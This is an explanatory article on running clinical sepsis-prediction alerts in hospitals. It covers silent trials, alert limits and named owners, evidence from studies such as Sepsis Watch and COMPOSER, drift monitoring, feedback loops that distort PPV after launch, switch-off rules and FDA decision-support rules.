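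Duke University Hospital ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months before launching it in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) reports that the team used this time to fix mismatches between the model and the hospital's data formats. The team set the threshold based on both PPV and the number of alerts. Clinical leaders then checked it by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay. If they saw a patient who needed immediate action, they were to contact the ward. Any hospital running a silent trial needs a similar rule for people who can see the scores.

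The University of California San Diego did the same with COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis within the next four hours. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that physicians reviewed its output in real time and that the team adjusted the algorithm in response. Results from before the last adjustment apply to an older version, so a hospital that makes such changes should finish with a period in which it leaves the algorithm unchanged.

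The length of the silent trial depends on how common the event is and how far ahead the model predicts. The invented hospital collects 100 events in four weeks. With the same number of patients but 29 non-events for every event, that would take about 17 weeks. At the 0.28% sepsis rate of one group of children's emergency departments, it would take about four years. A small department may not be able to wait for enough events to estimate sensitivity precisely, but it can still check the data feed and count the alerts.

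A model can perform worse on live data than on old records even when the average across models barely changes. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in three German hospitals. The average AUC at discharge was 0.948 on old records and 0.942 on live data, but at one hospital the AUC for delirium at the end of the first day fell from 0.853 to 0.809. The software stored every request for a prediction, so the researchers could run each hospital's models on the other hospitals' patients without installing them there. The average AUC dropped to 0.863 in that test. A hospital can use such a log to test a new version of its own model.

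*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), who found no formal guidance on silent trials and wide variation in how researchers describe them. A hospital should therefore write down the criteria for passing before the trial starts. At the German hospitals, a model had to meet set criteria in each department before it could send alerts there.

### A limit, an owner and a written reason

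The hospital also needs to agree with staff on how many alerts they can answer. At Duke, a rapid response nurse received the alerts and phoned the emergency physicians. The team agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. The actual load was much lower, with about 7 high-risk patients a day on average and another 14 who already met the sepsis criteria.

A limit on alerts should apply to busy shifts, because an average doesn't show them. The invented hospital averages about 3.6 alerts per 12-hour shift. If staff agree to answer up to six, and alerts arrive independently and at the same rate day and night, about one shift in fourteen will go over the limit. If the hospital lowered the cut-off until the average was six, about four shifts in ten would go over. Real alerts tend to cluster when the hospital is full, so both figures are probably too low.

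Someone also has to be responsible for the cut-off. Duke set up a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders, which approved every change to Sepsis Watch and received weekly reports. A committee can review changes, but it can't meet at three in the morning when a faulty data feed sets off fifty alerts, so one named person should have the authority to turn the alert off. The invented hospital's record might read:

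- **Cut-off:** a predicted risk of one in seven, on version 1 of the model.
- **Reason:** staff would make six needless bedside checks to reach one more patient with the event.
- **Evidence:** four weeks of silent running, with 100 events, 200 alerts and a PPV of 40%.
- **Limit:** six alerts per shift.
- **Owner:** a named consultant and a named deputy.
- **Next review:** a fixed date, or sooner if the software or the response to an alert changes.

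The written reason matters most when someone proposes a change. If the response to an alert goes from a bedside check to a course of antibiotics, the next owner can see from that reason that the old trade-off no longer applies.

### What alerts have done for patients

Several studies have found that alerts improve care, but the evidence that they save lives is weaker.

The most encouraging before-and-after result comes from COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis seen at two emergency departments before its launch with 1,152 seen in the five months after. They had set the cut-off to catch 80% of cases, which had given a PPV of 20% in earlier tests. After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model of earlier trends predicted without the alert. They therefore estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage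 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended tests and treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths depends on the model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The rate was 10.3% before the launch and fell by only 0.8 points. The prediction accounts for the other 1.1 points.

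Nurses received 235 alerts a month, far fewer than the roughly 960 needed to catch 80% of about 240 monthly sepsis cases with a PPV of 20%. The live system skipped patients whose sepsis treatment had already begun, muted repeats for 8 to 12 hours and showed an alert only when a nurse opened the patient's chart. If a fifth of the live alerts were correct, they flagged about 225 patients with sepsis over the whole period. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, so saving 22 would mean preventing nearly all of those deaths.

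That seems unlikely. The live PPV may have been much higher than 20%, or the flagged patients may have been unusually ill. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may also have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the alert. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although both used the same model and cut-off, so the model's high AUC (about 0.94) did not guarantee a benefit.

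*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on an alert for nurses at two children's emergency departments. When a score passed the threshold, staff gathered to discuss the patient. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. After the launch, patients with sepsis received fluids 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was borderline. The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 patients) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but the change was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a small rise.

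Part of that fall may come from a change in who counted as having sepsis. Recorded sepsis rose from 0.28% of visits to 0.34%. If the alert led doctors to identify and treat milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alert saved no lives. Deaths of patients with sepsis fell much less, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 visits.

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested pages that warned clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was about to miss the recommended care. Among the 670 patients whose clinicians got the pages, 22.7% received the recommended care, compared with 17.1% of the other 707. Death rates were similar, at 8.4% and 8.3%, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference in deaths of almost three percentage points in either direction.

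Some small trials have found benefits. Boussina and colleagues describe a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues of 142 patients, in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. They also mention a randomised project at one hospital in which patients whose care used Epic's sepsis score spent more days alive and out of hospital. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, probably about the same project, reports faster antibiotics and shorter stays. A score that ranks patients only moderately well can apparently still help if it leads to earlier treatment.

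The large effect often quoted for TREWS, another sepsis warning system, comes from a weaker comparison. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But all of these patients had an alert, so the comparison is between faster and slower responses. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because a quick response is more likely on a well-staffed shift or when the infection is obvious. Both factors could affect survival regardless of the alert.

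A hospital group that plans to introduce an alert everywhere can learn more by randomising the order in which wards get it. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes how the SCREEN trial did this with an alert based on qSOFA, a simple bedside score. All 45 wards began with the alert running but hidden. Every two months, the alert became visible on five more wards, chosen at random, until all had it. The wards where it was still hidden provided a comparison from the same months, which a before-and-after study lacks. The planned sample was 65,250 patients, far more than one hospital could collect in a short trial.

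### Drift: when the alert changes but the AUC does not

A model's performance can change after launch because patients, treatments, record-keeping or software change. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) looked for this *drift* at two German hospitals, using models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. The researchers trained the models on older records and tested them on later years, up to 2021. No model's AUC changed significantly at either hospital, even during the pandemic. But at the community hospital, the same cut-offs produced more alerts every year. These are its results for sepsis:

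| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Stays with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Stays with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Highest possible PPV | 14% | 11% | 8% | 10% |

The last row shows what the PPV would be if the alert caught every case. Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the share of stays with an alert was 45% higher. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it is related to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. However, records also grew at the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, where the alert rate for sepsis stayed near 13%.

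Net benefit did not change significantly, and the paper concludes that the models remained as useful as before. At a sepsis cut-off of 2.7%, however, about 36 false alarms cancel one true positive. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit by only 0.14 per 100, which is hard to detect. Staff would notice the extra work much sooner. The paper also mentions another hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during the pandemic.

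A hospital should therefore monitor several figures, starting with those it can measure before outcomes are known. It can count alerts every day and compare the model's inputs with their usual range. In San Diego, a dashboard tracked the median of every input against limits taken from the training data. Event rates and PPV take longer because the hospital has to wait for outcomes, and checking calibration requires many more events.

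PPV is noisy over short periods. Boussina and colleagues checked sensitivity and PPV every two weeks and planned to retrain the model if performance fell below set limits. Their model produces about 108 alerts in two weeks, so a PPV of 20% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, and one check could easily miss a drop to 15%. Pooling results over several months would show a slow decline more reliably, while the daily alert count would catch a sudden fault.

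Reading some of the alerts also helps to identify false triggers. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined a children's intensive care unit where alerts went off more than twice as often as staff wanted, and many came after clinicians had already recognised severe sepsis. Routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts. Removing that false trigger would reduce alerts without the missed cases that a higher cut-off might cause.

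### Why a working alert spoils its own statistics

Suppose staff at the invented hospital start acting on the alert, and treatment prevents half of the events among flagged patients. The same 200 patients get alerts, but only 40 of them now have the event. Treatment prevented it in another 40, so they appear in the records as false alarms.

| | Silent running | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
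| Events among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Events among the 500 unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
| Event rate in all 700 patients | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| NPV | 96% | 96% |
| AUC | 0.88 | about 0.80 |

PPV, sensitivity and AUC all look worse, even though the model has not changed and 40 patients have avoided the event. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows the same effect in simulations. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% too low and observed PPV about 65% too low, in relative terms.

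Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. Suppose the hospital recalibrates the model to match the new outcomes, which halves the predicted risk of every flagged patient, but keeps the cut-off at one in seven. A patient whose risk without treatment is one in seven now gets a prediction of 7% and no alert. The hospital flags only 115 patients and misses 17 whom the old alert would have caught. About nine of those 17 have an event that treatment would have prevented.

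Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They also describe the opposite loop, in which a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Their example is a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival, even if ECMO has since improved and would now save some of these patients.

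An alert's statistics can look good while patients are dying unnecessarily. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies the exact conditions under which a model can harm patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well after launch. It also finds that a decline in this separation may be a sign of benefit. A hospital therefore can't tell from the AUC after launch whether an alert is helping.

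Many definitions of sepsis require doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can turn a patient into a recorded case and raise the PPV. This may partly explain the rise in recorded sepsis at the children's emergency departments. The treatment effect and this recording effect can change PPV in opposite directions.

If the hospital knows how many events the alert prevented, it can correct for the treatment effect. In terms of counts, the correction from Ansari and colleagues is

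PPV without the alert's effect = observed PPV + events prevented / number of alerts

In the example this is 20% + 40/200, or 40%. It is hard to know that the alert prevented 40 events. Ansari and colleagues estimate this from the change in how many patients receive the treatment and from the treatment's effect on the event. The estimate is wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records don't show, and the hospital can't test for that. Their method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it can't yet be used for most sepsis alerts.

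The alternatives have drawbacks too. Withholding the alert from randomly chosen patients gives results the alert hasn't influenced, but is hard to defend once the alert is part of normal care. Adding treatment as an input to the model can make the problem worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn to associate treatment with danger. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice. A falling PPV may mean that the treatment works, but this is less likely if clinicians ignore most alerts.

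Ansari and colleagues show that NPV stays correct as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts, so the event rate among unflagged patients (1 − NPV) is useful to monitor after launch. At the invented hospital this rate is 4%, and four weeks of data would normally give an estimate between about 2.5% and 6%. A sustained rise would suggest that the model is missing more patients, regardless of any change in outcomes among those it flags.

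The alert also does not influence the results collected during silent running, so the hospital should keep them permanently. It can use them to recalibrate the model as long as the hospital's patients have not changed much.

### When to switch the alert off

Clinical AI Beyond Development reports that many papers call for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but that there is little direct evidence of how organisations do this in practice. The invented hospital could write its conditions next to the cut-off:

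- Return to silent running the same day if the alert rate or a main input jumps after a software change.
- Pause the alert if more than one shift in five exceeds the agreed limit over two weeks. Chance alone would rarely cause this if alerts arrived independently.
- Review the model if more than 35 of 500 unflagged patients have the event in four weeks, compared with the usual 20.
- Review the alert if its PPV falls below the cut-off of one in seven.
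- Switch the alert off if it has no named owner.

A PPV below the cut-off triggers a review instead of an automatic stop because treatment that prevents events also lowers the PPV. If treatment prevented three quarters of the events among flagged patients, the PPV would fall to 10%, below the cut-off. An automatic rule would then switch off an alert that had prevented 60 events in four weeks.

The review would look at how many flagged patients were treated and whether doctors, reading a sample of charts, think those patients were in danger. If that doesn't settle whether the alert helps, the hospital could hide it on some wards for a few weeks. Patients there would lose the warnings, so the hospital should do this only if it is truly unsure of the benefit.

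### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), this version replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026.

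Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. One excludes programs that analyse medical images or signals, so a mammography or ECG model does not qualify. A sepsis score based on laboratory results and nursing records may qualify if it meets the other three. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth, which requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

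This affects what an alert should show. COMPOSER lists the main reasons for each alert, which gives a nurse something to check. Holdsworth and colleagues planned alerts that all carried the same statement, which would give clinicians much less to check. At Duke, the team worked with regulatory officials so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support, not a diagnostic device. An attending physician had to confirm each case before it went on the treatment list. But the team had given low priority to making the model's reasoning visible, and confirming a diagnosis independently is not quite the same as reviewing the basis for an alert.

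None of the four criteria concerns accuracy, the choice of cut-off or testing at the hospital that will use the software. A sepsis alert can therefore be exempt from device regulation even if nobody has tested it on local patients. The exemption does not require the validation that Wong and colleagues recommend for Epic's second model.

Regulators have traditionally assessed a fixed product, so devices that learn or change after approval raise a different problem. San Diego called its retraining plan a *predetermined change control plan*, borrowing the FDA's term for a plan in which a device maker describes changes in advance. Such a plan specifies when retraining will happen, but it also needs to specify how the developers will account for treatment. Otherwise, a successful alert could trigger its own retraining.

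Balcarcel and colleagues point out a similar gap in the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, which does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect its performance after launch. They want future rules to include real-time audits, monitoring after launch and periodic recalibration. But recalibrating without adjusting for treatment could do harm, because it would lower the predicted risks of the patients the alert had helped most.
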